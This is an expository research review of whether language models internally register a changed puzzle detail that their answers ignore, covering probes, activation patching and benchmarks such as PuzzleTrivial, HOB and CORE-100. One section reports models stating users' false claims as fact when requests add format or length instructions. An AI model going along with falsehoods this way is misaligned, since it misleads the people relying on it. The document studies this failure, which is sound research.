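# Whether language models internally register a changed detail that their answer ignores

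## The question, and four things "register" can mean

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting one word after another. When given a well-known problem with one detail changed, it often returns the answer to the original. Researchers have documented this in competition mathematics and logic puzzles. They have done much less work on what happens inside the model, and in particular on whether its internal numbers record the change even when the answer does not reflect it. A system that could read such a record might ask the user what they meant, or decline to answer, instead of giving a wrong reply.

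### An altered rabbit problem

Fibonacci's rabbit problem is to count the pairs of rabbits descended from a single pair if each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month. The count runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with each number the sum of the previous two. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes one condition by making the rabbit pair permanently infertile, so the population stays constant. A model that answered without extended working got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, dismissed the literal reading as "trivial", treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the familiar growth series.

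The growth series is the *template answer* here, meaning the answer that is right for the familiar version of a problem but wrong for the version in the prompt. The words "permanently infertile" are the *altered detail*, the word, number or condition that makes the prompt differ from the familiar version. An altered detail can also be a condition from the familiar version that the prompt omits.

In this case the model's written working mentions the infertility and explains it away. Other wrong answers never mention the altered detail, which leaves open whether the model registered it internally. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) cautions that written reasoning that never acknowledges a cue does not show that the cue had no internal effect. Jang and colleagues report a "perception score" for each model, but it is also based on text. A second model reads the first fifteen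 paragraphs of working and judges whether they reflect the conditions of the problem.

### How a transformer reads a prompt, and how researchers look inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Within a layer, attention lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes *attention weights*, which set how much each earlier token contributes to a token's update. A small feed-forward network then transforms every vector separately. A *hidden state* is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability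 for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Information therefore flows only forwards through the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally that the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. If a prompt mentions the infertility in its first sentence, before it mentions monthly breeding or a final count, the hidden state at "infertile" cannot mark a conflict with a growth series that the text has not yet called for. Evidence of a conflict has to come from later tokens, often the last one in the prompt, whose state is used to predict the next word. Reasoning models complicate this because their own working becomes input. Once a model has written "temporarily infertile", everything after that builds on those words as well as on the prompt.

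Three techniques recur in the research.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one property of a prompt, such as whether the rabbits in it can breed, from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds on prompts outside its training set, the hidden states contain information that correlates with that property and that a weighted sum can extract.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run and lets the model continue from there. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the model and prompt stay fixed and the model always picks the most likely next token, so any change in the answer comes from the patched state.

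*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as h ← h + aV, where h is the hidden states at one layer, V is the direction and a is its strength. If the answers shift as the strength a increases, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on it without steering.

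Researchers also read off attention weights directly, and they measure surprisal, which is high when the model had given a word a low probability.

### Four senses

The verb "register" can stand for four claims of very different strength.

*Presence* is the weakest meaning. It holds if an observer can read the changed word from the model's internal state. In the rabbit problem, this would mean that someone could tell from the hidden states that the prompt contained "permanently infertile".

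*Recognition of deviation* requires the internal state to mark that the prompt departs from a familiar version, in this case that it is an unusual rabbit problem. If the mark concerns departure from a familiar text, it should also appear for other altered puzzles. For example, Jang and colleagues altered the puzzle of finding a heavier coin among twelve so that all the coins weigh the same.

*Recognition of consequence* requires the state to indicate that the template answer (1, 1, 2, 3, 5) is wrong for these rabbits.

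*Use* means that the internal signal affects the model's answer. Here it would push the answer away from the growth series and towards a constant population.

A model can recognize that a prompt deviates from the familiar text without recognizing the consequence for the answer. Replacing the rabbits with hares changes the familiar text but leaves the growth series correct. A signal for deviation should therefore respond to both the hares and the infertility, whereas a signal for consequence should respond only to the infertility. A model might even respond to a deviation by wrongly undoing it. Jang and colleagues use the term "input distrust" for cases where a reasoning model treats an unusual condition as a typing or translation error. One of their prompts stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model took the statement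 for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. We would expect a trace like that if the model internally marked the deviation and the mark caused it to restore the template.

In a related philosophy paper, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for the claim that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Presence, recognition of deviation and recognition of consequence all fall under the first criterion, since each is a claim about information but concerns a different property, and use is the second criterion.

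The criterion of misrepresentation adds another possible explanation for the rabbit failure. The model's internal states may have wrongly marked the pair as one that would breed in time, rather than carrying a correct signal that went unused. The phrase "temporarily infertile" fits this explanation at least as well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects that tying the definition to a task makes claims about representation less general. That objection is weaker here because the failure to be explained occurs on one particular kind of task.

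### Presence is close to trivial

The altered detail was part of the input, so it would be odd if the internal state had lost it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Write r(s) for the last-layer hidden state at the final token of prompt s. For a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting parameters and any finite number of ordinary training steps, the theorem states that, with probability one,

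s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′).

Two different prompts never end in exactly the same state unless an engineer deliberately constructs exceptional parameter settings, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors. The researchers also compared the final-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches. They counted two states as equal if they were within one millionth of each other, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. Their algorithm for recovering a prompt from its states tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting state matches. Using the states at every position, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, without an error.

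The theorem guarantees a difference, but the difference may be too small for any later computation to pick up, and a linear probe may not be able to find it. Even so, reporting that a model "contains" the word "infertile" after reading it adds very little. The dispute is about whether the model recognizes the deviation, whether it recognizes the consequence, and whether either recognition affects the answer.

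### What would count as evidence

Most of the useful tests use a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ only in the detail under study and have different correct answers. The ordinary rabbit problem and the version with infertile rabbits are an example. The version with hares is a control, because it changes the wording but not the correct answer.

| Sense | Observation in favour | Observation against |
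|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe reads the infertility from hidden states at later tokens, in wordings outside its training set | Probes stay at chance at every layer and position |
| Recognition of deviation | One probe separates altered from familiar versions of puzzles outside its training set, and counts the hares as altered | The probe fails on new puzzles, or a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt does equally well |
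| Recognition of consequence | A signal appears for changes that make the template answer wrong and not for harmless changes of similar size | The signal responds equally to the infertility and to the hares |
| Use | Patching or steering the signal moves the infertile version towards a constant population and leaves the ordinary version at the growth series | The answer stays put, or both versions shift together |

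A probe trained only on rabbit prompts, with the label "template answer wrong", can succeed by detecting the word "infertile". In that case, the hidden states contain the word, but the link between infertility and a wrong answer comes from the researcher's labels. This result supports only presence, so the table requires tests on new puzzles and harmless changes.

Work on other tasks also gives reasons for caution in interpreting internal signals. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, reports that probes could identify which items belonged to the correct solution more accurately than they could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not treat this as proof that the model had solved the task internally, because a probe can use information that the model does not use when generating its answer. *When Do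 Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that when models write free answers, a baseline using ten simple features of the visible text matches or beats probes on hidden states. An apparent internal signal may therefore contain nothing that a reader could not already see in the answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* notes that two rewordings of a prompt can both shift the hidden states a long way while only one changes the answer, so a large internal difference does not mean that the model uses it.

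### A deleted detail leaves no word to read

Some of the puzzles of Jang and colleagues change a premise and others leave out a constraint. An omission poses a different problem for a probe or an attention measurement than a changed premise does. If someone deletes the sentence that gives the rabbits' breeding rate, no token represents it, so presence in its ordinary sense does not apply. The model could mark the deviation only by retrieving the expected condition from its training and detecting that the text lacks it. The consequence is also different, because the text no longer determines the number of rabbits and the sensible response is to ask for the rate.

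*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder omissions are to detect than insertions. It gave fourteen models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines. They scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. Their scores fell by 56.9% on average with omissions. The researchers suspect this is because the attention mechanism draws on tokens, and a gap has none. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation, though a placeholder also shows the model where to look. The models, none newer than 2025, were given the full original, whereas a model answering an altered version of a famous puzzle has only what it retained of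 the original from training.

A model can also correctly state that a problem is missing information and fail to act on it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) removed premises from mathematics problems. In about 20% of the failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to ask for information, but did not ask.

### The failures that researchers have studied from the inside

No published study appears to have measured a model's hidden states while it worked on altered versions of famous puzzles. Existing studies of those puzzles examine behaviour. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, for example, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and analysed the models' answers and written steps. The internal evidence comes from studies of related failures, each of which differs from the rabbit case in a way that limits how far its findings apply.

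The most closely related case is probably the unstated constraint. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) starts from a widely circulated question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The short distance prompts a stock reply, much as the rabbits do. But the question is not an altered version of a familiar problem, and the prompt omits the decisive fact, so the model has to supply it. Li and colleagues pair each scenario with a version in which the constraint no longer applies, and set four conditions. A probe must decode whether the constraint applies, and do so equally well for both versions. The strength of the decoded signal must predict how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the stock one. Finally, patching in a state from a prompt that spells out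 the constraint must correct the answer without disrupting the answer to the paired version. The prediction and patching conditions concern use. Decoding is harder to classify because the paired prompts differ in wording, so accurate decoding by itself could reflect presence alone.

Other experiments use false claims inside routine requests, where a user asks the model to work on a text that contains an error and the model does so without correcting it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) measures the model's surprise at the false words and its attention to them, layer by layer. As in the rabbit problem, the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the output ignores the conflict. But here the training is right, so an internal signal of the conflict would be a reason to correct the user, whereas in an altered puzzle, where the prompt is right, the same signal would be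 a reason to follow the user's wording over the remembered version.

Problems made unsolvable by a small change resemble altered puzzles more closely on the surface. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) studies directions in hidden states that relate to whether a mathematics problem has a solution, and separately labels each response by whether the model treated the problem as solvable. As with altered puzzles, the familiar routine fails, but these problems have no correct answer and need not be famous. A signal that a problem has no solution might not appear for the infertile rabbits puzzle, which can be solved.

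Finally, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) used patching to trace memorised benchmark answers to the feed-forward networks of a Qwen model, and found no comparable pattern in a LLaMA model. The problems were unaltered and the recalled answers were correct, so the experiment suggests where a template answer might come from but doesn't show what happens to a changed word inside the model.

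## What the answers alone show

Most of what researchers know about altered problems comes from comparing models' answers with the correct ones. These comparisons show how often models fail and which changes cause errors. Carefully designed comparisons can also show that a detail affected the model's decision even though its final answer stayed wrong.

### Altered puzzles and literal look-alikes

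In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed constraints or numbers in puzzles so that a different answer, often a trivial one, became correct. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Because they all walk the same way round, the chance of a head-on collision is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, which is right for the familiar version, where each ant picks its own direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The wording is odd enough that a person might also suspect a mistake, so this is a weaker case than the infertile rabbits.

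Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested six closed models on all 149 variants. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranged from 22.1% (Mistral 7B) to 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B). They describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect.

These scores probably overstate how often models gave the template answer. Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, whether the model repeated the familiar puzzle's answer or made an unrelated mistake. The marking was also strict. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur. The accepted answer is that the dog is bald, so a reply that the river was frozen would be marked wrong.

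A tighter comparison scores the same models on each altered item and its original. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 30 riddles collected from the internet with a look-alike written to need only a literal answer. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the look-alike, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

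The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models ten times each and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. None of the models used extended reasoning. On average, they answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the look-alikes correctly. The 100 people who took the same test got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right. Of the models' errors on look-alikes, 90.8% involved a trick or a non-literal reading that the problem did not need. That category is wider than the template answer, since a model's answer can rely on a new trick instead of repeating the old one.

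Fascendini and colleagues then measured how well each model remembered the original riddles. They gave the model the first 40% of a riddle's words, asked it to continue word for word, and scored how closely the result matched the real ending. After adjusting for differences between models and between riddles, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.43 times the odds of answering the riddle correctly, but 0.76 times the odds of answering its look-alike correctly. Models therefore tended to make more errors on the altered versions of riddles they remembered well, as we would expect if they were retrieving template answers.

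How much of the original text a model retains doesn't determine how well it handles the look-alikes, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, more than any other model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.7% on the riddles and 34.6% on the look-alikes, the lowest look-alike score of the nine models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on the riddles and 86.0% on the look-alikes.

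### Working that mentions the change

Both of these tests grade final answers. Jang and colleagues also examined the models' written working on PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 altered puzzles covering ten concepts. Their perception score is the share of responses whose early working reflects the altered condition. They compared this score with accuracy for seven families of models, sampling each puzzle sixteen times in the main experiments. The table shows four of these families, with and without long reasoning. The last column includes only the responses whose early working reflected the altered condition.

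| Model | Working reflects the change | Correct answer | Correct when the working reflects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 86.2% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 97.4% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0% | 54.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 89.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 79.7% | 52.8% | 65.9% |
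| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 94.1% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 94.1% | 65.6% | 69.4% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-235B almost always wrote something that reflected the altered condition, but its answer was wrong more than 60% of the time. In these cases the altered detail clearly appeared in the model's text, but it is less clear whether the model understood what followed from it. The judging model could count working as reflecting the condition even if only some passages did, and a model can restate a condition without drawing any conclusion from it.

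Jang and colleagues also examined when models start following the familiar solution. They used a text-embedding model to turn each paragraph of a model's working into a vector, then measured the share of paragraphs closer to the original problem's solution than to the altered problem's. Accuracy held up until this share reached roughly 40%, then fell steeply. In wrong responses from reasoning models, the share tended to grow over the course of the working.

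Researchers tested Qwen3-32B on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they cut the model off after 2,000 tokens of working, its accuracy on the altered problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The model often had enough to solve the altered problem early on and went wrong by continuing, although some of the altered problems may need less working.

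Longer reasoning does not hurt in every test. On *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so the gap may have little to do with reasoning. The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about reasoning because it runs the same model in both thinking and non-thinking modes.

The *PHANTOM RECALL* and PuzzleTrivial results come from models from 2024 and 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* tests newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only without extended reasoning, so its low scores don't show how those models perform with it.

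### The car wash and paired prompts

The most careful behavioural work follows from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The correct answer depends on an unstated constraint. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

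The paper mainly argues that even a correct answer here is hard to interpret. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because driving is its safe default for any question of this kind. To tell which, a researcher has to ask about a trip that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. A model that took account of the constraint will switch to "walk", while one with a fixed preference will still answer "drive".

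Li and colleagues first measured how widespread the failure is, using a set of 500 prompts called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark). Each scenario sets a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic prompts where the requirement applied. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash case, averaging 61.5%, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other four kinds of requirement. In 19 scenarios that came in three cue strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

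HOB also has versions with the requirement removed, but their wording often differs a good deal from the originals. Of 100 such pairs that the researchers checked, only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs. They therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, in which each of 100 scenarios has four versions:

- *Active*: the unstated constraint applies.
- *Removed*: a small edit lifts the constraint. In one scenario "couch" becomes "lamp", which a person can carry.
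- *Explicit*: the Active version plus a clause that states the requirement, for instance that the couch is too heavy to carry.
- *Salience control*: the Active version plus an irrelevant clause of similar length and form, for instance about the colour of the couch's cover.

The fourth version controls for the possibility that any extra clause about the couch might draw attention to it. Comparing this version with the Explicit version isolates the effect of what the clause states. Five people judged every version of each candidate scenario, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the right action.

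For each model, p(A) is the probability of choosing the action that respects the constraint (driving, in the car-wash case) when the constraint is active. p(R) is the probability of choosing that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = p(A) − p(R).

Li and colleagues gave each prompt to ten models seven times, as a choice between two labelled options. A model that always switches correctly between driving and walking scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.

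| Model | p(A) | p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
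| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Every model applied removed constraints more often than it missed active ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the Active prompts, but it also chose the cautious action in 18% of the trials where nothing required it. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The comparison slightly favors the raters, because scenarios were kept based on the raters' agreement.

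The table also shows why accuracy on Active prompts misleads. A fairer measure averages accuracy over both versions, ½[p(A) + 1 − p(R)]. Subtracting it from p(A) leaves

½[p(R) − (1 − p(A))],

which is half the gap between the two error rates. If a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, its Active score is too generous. GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 on Active prompts and 0.805 on the balanced measure. The same bias affects attempts to fix the problem: of twelve preregistered tests of corrective prompts, only one improved selectivity.

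Frontier models still failed on the car-wash type of question, in which an object has to be at the destination. The pooled p(A) was 0.73 on these questions, against 0.92 to 1.00 for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of these samples. The test used API model versions from July 2026.

Compared with the salience control, the Explicit prompts, which state the requirement, raised the rate of correct choices by 0.16 in Llama 4 Scout, 0.12 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.11 in Qwen3-32B. No other model gained more than 0.07. These gains suggest that the three models failed to notice the requirement, since we might expect a reminder to do little if they had already worked it out and merely failed to act on it. The evidence is not decisive, because a model may also give more weight to a stated fact than to one it has inferred.

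### How far the constraint moves the decision

A choice between two options hides how close the decision was. For seven open-weight models, Li and colleagues could read the probabilities directly. They appended a fixed marker for the final answer to each prompt and computed

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

This is the log-odds of "walk". At zero the two words are equally likely, and a positive value favours "walk". If we consider only these two words, the probability of "walk" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

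Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. The researchers then varied the distance in fourteen steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the constraint *gates* a model's decision, meaning that it settles the decision by itself, the model would choose driving to the car wash at every distance, and its curve would be flat and below zero. If the constraint is only one consideration among several, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower.

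All seven models showed the second pattern. The two curves correlated at 0.80 or more, and the car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds, depending on the model. The six failing models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, where driving starts to look attractive for any errand. For the car wash, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, but its curve sloped like the rest. It got the answer right because it had little preference for walking in general, with a score of only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away.

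A large shift in a model's score can leave its sampled answers unchanged. Suppose a model scores +9 for walking to a nearby coffee shop and +5 for walking to a car wash at the same distance. The constraint has lowered the score by 4, which makes "drive" about 55 times more likely relative to "walk", but the probability of "walk" falls only from 99.99% to 99.3%. Someone who sampled seven answers about the car wash would see "walk" all seven times in about 95% of cases, and would conclude that the model had ignored the car. The measured scores for Qwen3-32B at 10 metres are close to these, at +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash.

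A detail may therefore affect an answer that seems to ignore it. It is less certain that the *constraint* caused the effect, because the car-wash prompts also mention a car and the coffee-shop prompts don't. The word "car" may make "drive" more likely by association, without the model recognizing that the car has to be there. In the terms used for the rabbits, that would be presence with an influence on the answer, but no recognition of consequence.

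Another experiment in the paper adds to this doubt. Li and colleagues replaced parts of the car-wash question and measured how far the score moved. Changing the goal from washing a car to buying a coffee removes the constraint, so it ought to push the score towards walking. But changes to the goal had small effects in varying directions. In the six failing models, a contradictory distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as a contradictory goal. The researchers treat these ratios as a rough guide, because 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement for 100 metres. The altered prompt still mentioned the car wash, so part of the shift between the two curves may come from that phrase.

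The size of the shift varies between questions too. On the question about a driver who needs to replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, the average shift was 11.2 log-odds in Qwen3-4B and only 0.2 in Qwen3.5-27B. A shift of 0.2 is so small that the constraint may have had no effect on Qwen3.5-27B.

### False claims inside routine requests

Tests on altered puzzles rarely check whether a model could have spotted the change under easier conditions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* includes this check. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 300 short requests, each containing a false claim, and reviewed them all by hand. One request is for the key features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car reached customers in 2012.

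Each model received the request alone and then with routine additions: background about the user, a format or length for the output, and an instruction to keep to the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when given the Tesla request alone. In the longer version, the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose limited to exactly what the request outlined, and the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

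The *suppression rate* is how often a model goes along with a claim when the additions are present, counting only the claims it corrected in the bare request. The rate was 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 47.4% for LLaMA3.1-8B. It was above 80% for four other models: Grok 4.1 Fast (81.2%), Gemini 3 Flash (82.9%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (84.0%) and GPT-5.1 (89.6%).

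These rates are high because the researchers tried up to ten longer versions of each request and recorded suppression if the model went along with the claim in any of them. The rates therefore measure how easily ordinary wording can bring out the failure, not how often a user would encounter it. In a separate test that combined all the additions, six models stated the false claim as fact in 4.0% to 60.0% of cases.

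Some of the additions also explicitly discourage correction, with phrases such as "no disclaimers needed". A model that offers no correction after such a phrase may be following an instruction. When the researchers added the components one at a time, an instruction to keep to the task raised the rate of unhedged compliance by an average of 10.1 percentage points, a length limit raised it by 8.9, and background about the user raised it by only 0.4.

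Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of the claims without a length limit, 29.3% under a limit of 50 words, and 39.5% under a limit of 3,000 words. Lack of space does not explain the effect of the limit, because 3,000 words leave ample room for a correction.

The models had corrected the same claims in the bare requests, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why they did not correct them in the fuller ones. However, a model that can detect an error in a bare request may fail to detect it when the request also specifies a format, a length and a purpose.

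### Failure to notice and failure to act

A model may give a template answer either because it never formed an internal state marking that the familiar answer no longer fits, or because it formed such a state but other influences on the answer outweighed it.

A car-wash score of +5 could result from a pull of +9 towards walking and a contribution of −4 from the constraint, or from a pull of +5 and no contribution. The final word is the same in both cases. A well-matched control prompt can distinguish the two cases and so show whether the detail had an effect, but it cannot identify the internal state that produced the effect, because recognition of the consequence and a loose association between "car" and "drive" could both lower the score by 4.

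It also matters in practice whether a model failed to register the change or registered it without using it in the answer. A system meant to ask a question or decline to answer needs an internal signal to trigger that response. If the model registered the change, its hidden states contain such a signal, at least in principle; otherwise there are only the altered words in the prompt. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour and name probing and patching on minimal pairs as the natural next step.

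## Probes on paired prompts, and the checks they need

The couch and lamp prompts differ by one word and call for different answers. Researchers can train a probe on pairs like this to test whether a model's hidden states distinguish the two versions, including when its answers do not.

### How a probe learns from pairs

Li and colleagues used paired prompts in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, which shares three authors with *The Model Says Walk*. Each of their 100 scenarios has an Active version, where an unstated constraint applies, and a Removed version, where it does not. They ran the prompts through two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and saved the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer.

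They then trained a separate probe for each layer, using logistic regression. If h is the hidden state, the probe computes a score

z = w·h + b

and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the prompt is Active. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probability is high for Active prompts and low for Removed ones.

The last-token state in Qwen3-14B contains 5,120 numbers, far more than there are prompts. A linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always label every training prompt correctly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on those prompts means little. Li and colleagues divided the scenarios into five groups, or folds, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test. They kept all versions of a scenario in the same fold, so the probe's test score measures how well it handles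 new scenarios.

Another safeguard is a *control task*, which trains the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the property of interest. If the probe learns those labels just as well, its success on the real ones may reflect its flexibility more than what the model encodes. Random labels would be a poor control here, because no probe could predict them for unseen scenarios. A better control would use pairs in which a rewrite changes the wording but keeps the constraint. If a probe could tell originals from these harmless rewrites about 94% of the time, a similar score on Active and Removed prompts would be little evidence that the model registers the constraint. The probe study reports neither kind of control task.

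### Knowledge, symmetry and routing

Li and colleagues set thresholds in advance for three conditions that bear on the probe:

- *Knowledge*: at the best layer, the probe labels more than 80% of the held-out prompts correctly.
- *Symmetry*: its accuracy on the Active half and on the Removed half differs by at most five percentage points.
- *Routing*: the probe's score predicts how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, with a Spearman correlation above 0.30. This correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

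| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 27 | 20 |
| Accuracy on held-out scenarios | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Difference between the two halves | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Correlation with the decision, best layer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Highest correlation at any layer | 0.242 | 0.302 |

Both models met the first two conditions but missed the third at the best layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent the constraint but do not pass it on to the decision, which they call a routing problem rather than a knowledge problem. They also tested this by patching and got opposite results in the two models.

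The probe was more accurate than the models' answers. For Qwen3-14B, the probe was 94.5% accurate on 200 prompts, which is 11 mistakes. The model answered 76.2% of the Active prompts and 76.5% of the Removed prompts correctly, or about 47 mistakes per 200 prompts. The gap is much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, where the probe made 24 mistakes and the model made about 37 per 200. However, the comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples and the models received none.

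The symmetry result rules out a probe that does well only by calling nearly everything Active, but not one that has learned to recognise the style of the rewritten prompts. Such a probe would also do about equally well on both halves, since the training set contains equal numbers of each.

The routing result is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researchers measured the decision. They used the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. In Qwen3-14B this gap averaged +1.40 on Active prompts and +1.66 on Removed prompts. Both averages are positive, so the gap apparently measures the preference for whichever answer is correct in each version. A model that used the constraint perfectly would then have a high probe score and a large gap on Active prompts, and a low probe score and an equally large gap on Removed prompts. Across both versions, the score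 and the gap would hardly correlate. If Li and colleagues pooled the two versions, a weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the signal goes unused. This objection does not apply if they used only Active prompts, but the paper does not specify which prompts they used. It also describes its two highest correlations as below the threshold, although one of them, 0.302, is just above it.

A probe that picked up only on wording would produce the same overall pattern of high accuracy, equal performance on both halves and a weak link to the decision, because there is no reason to expect a prompt's style to go with a stronger or weaker preference. The conclusion that the models know the constraint therefore depends on whether wording alone could have produced the score.

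### Which pairs the researchers probed

The answer depends on which prompts the probe study used. It calls its 100 scenarios CORE100, while *The Model Says Walk* calls its human-checked minimal pairs CORE-100. Despite the similar names, these are probably different sets.

The probe study draws its scenarios from HOB, the earlier and looser benchmark, and its probes were very likely trained on HOB's rewrites. The stronger evidence for this is how closely the accuracy figures match. Both papers report results for the same 14 models on Active and Removed prompts, and all 28 figures agree to within 3.5 percentage points. The probe study's figures do not match those that Li and colleagues later obtained on the human-checked pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, answered 60% of the Removed prompts correctly in the probe study, 63% in HOB and 82% in the human-checked set. GPT-OSS-120B missed constraints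 more often than it over-applied them in the probe study and in HOB, but did the reverse on the human-checked pairs. These differences are weaker evidence because some of them could come from the answer format, since the later test offered two labelled options.

HOB's rewrites change much more than the constraint, so only four of the 100 that Li and colleagues checked for *The Model Says Walk* counted as minimal pairs. The two versions of a prompt differed in length by an average of 10.2 words, compared with 0.25 in the human-checked set, and by a median of 18 word-level edits, compared with two.

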